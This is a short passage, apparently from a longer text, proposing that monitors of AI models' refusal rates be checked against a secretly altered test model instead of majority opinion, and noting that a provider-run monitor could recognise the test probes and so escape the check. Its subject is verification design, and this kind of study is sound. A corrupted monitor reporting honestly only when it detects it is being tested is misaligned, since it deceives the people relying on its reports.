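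A fairer method would judge monitors against known answers instead of the majority's opinion. The group could run an openly published model itself, secretly change its refusal rate in some rounds, and ask every monitor to test it. An honest monitor that had been alone in reporting a change could then show that its reports are accurate. A corrupted monitor would also have to report truthfully on this model, unless it could tell which endpoint belonged to the group. A monitor run by the provider probably could, because the provider would see which probes reached its own servers.
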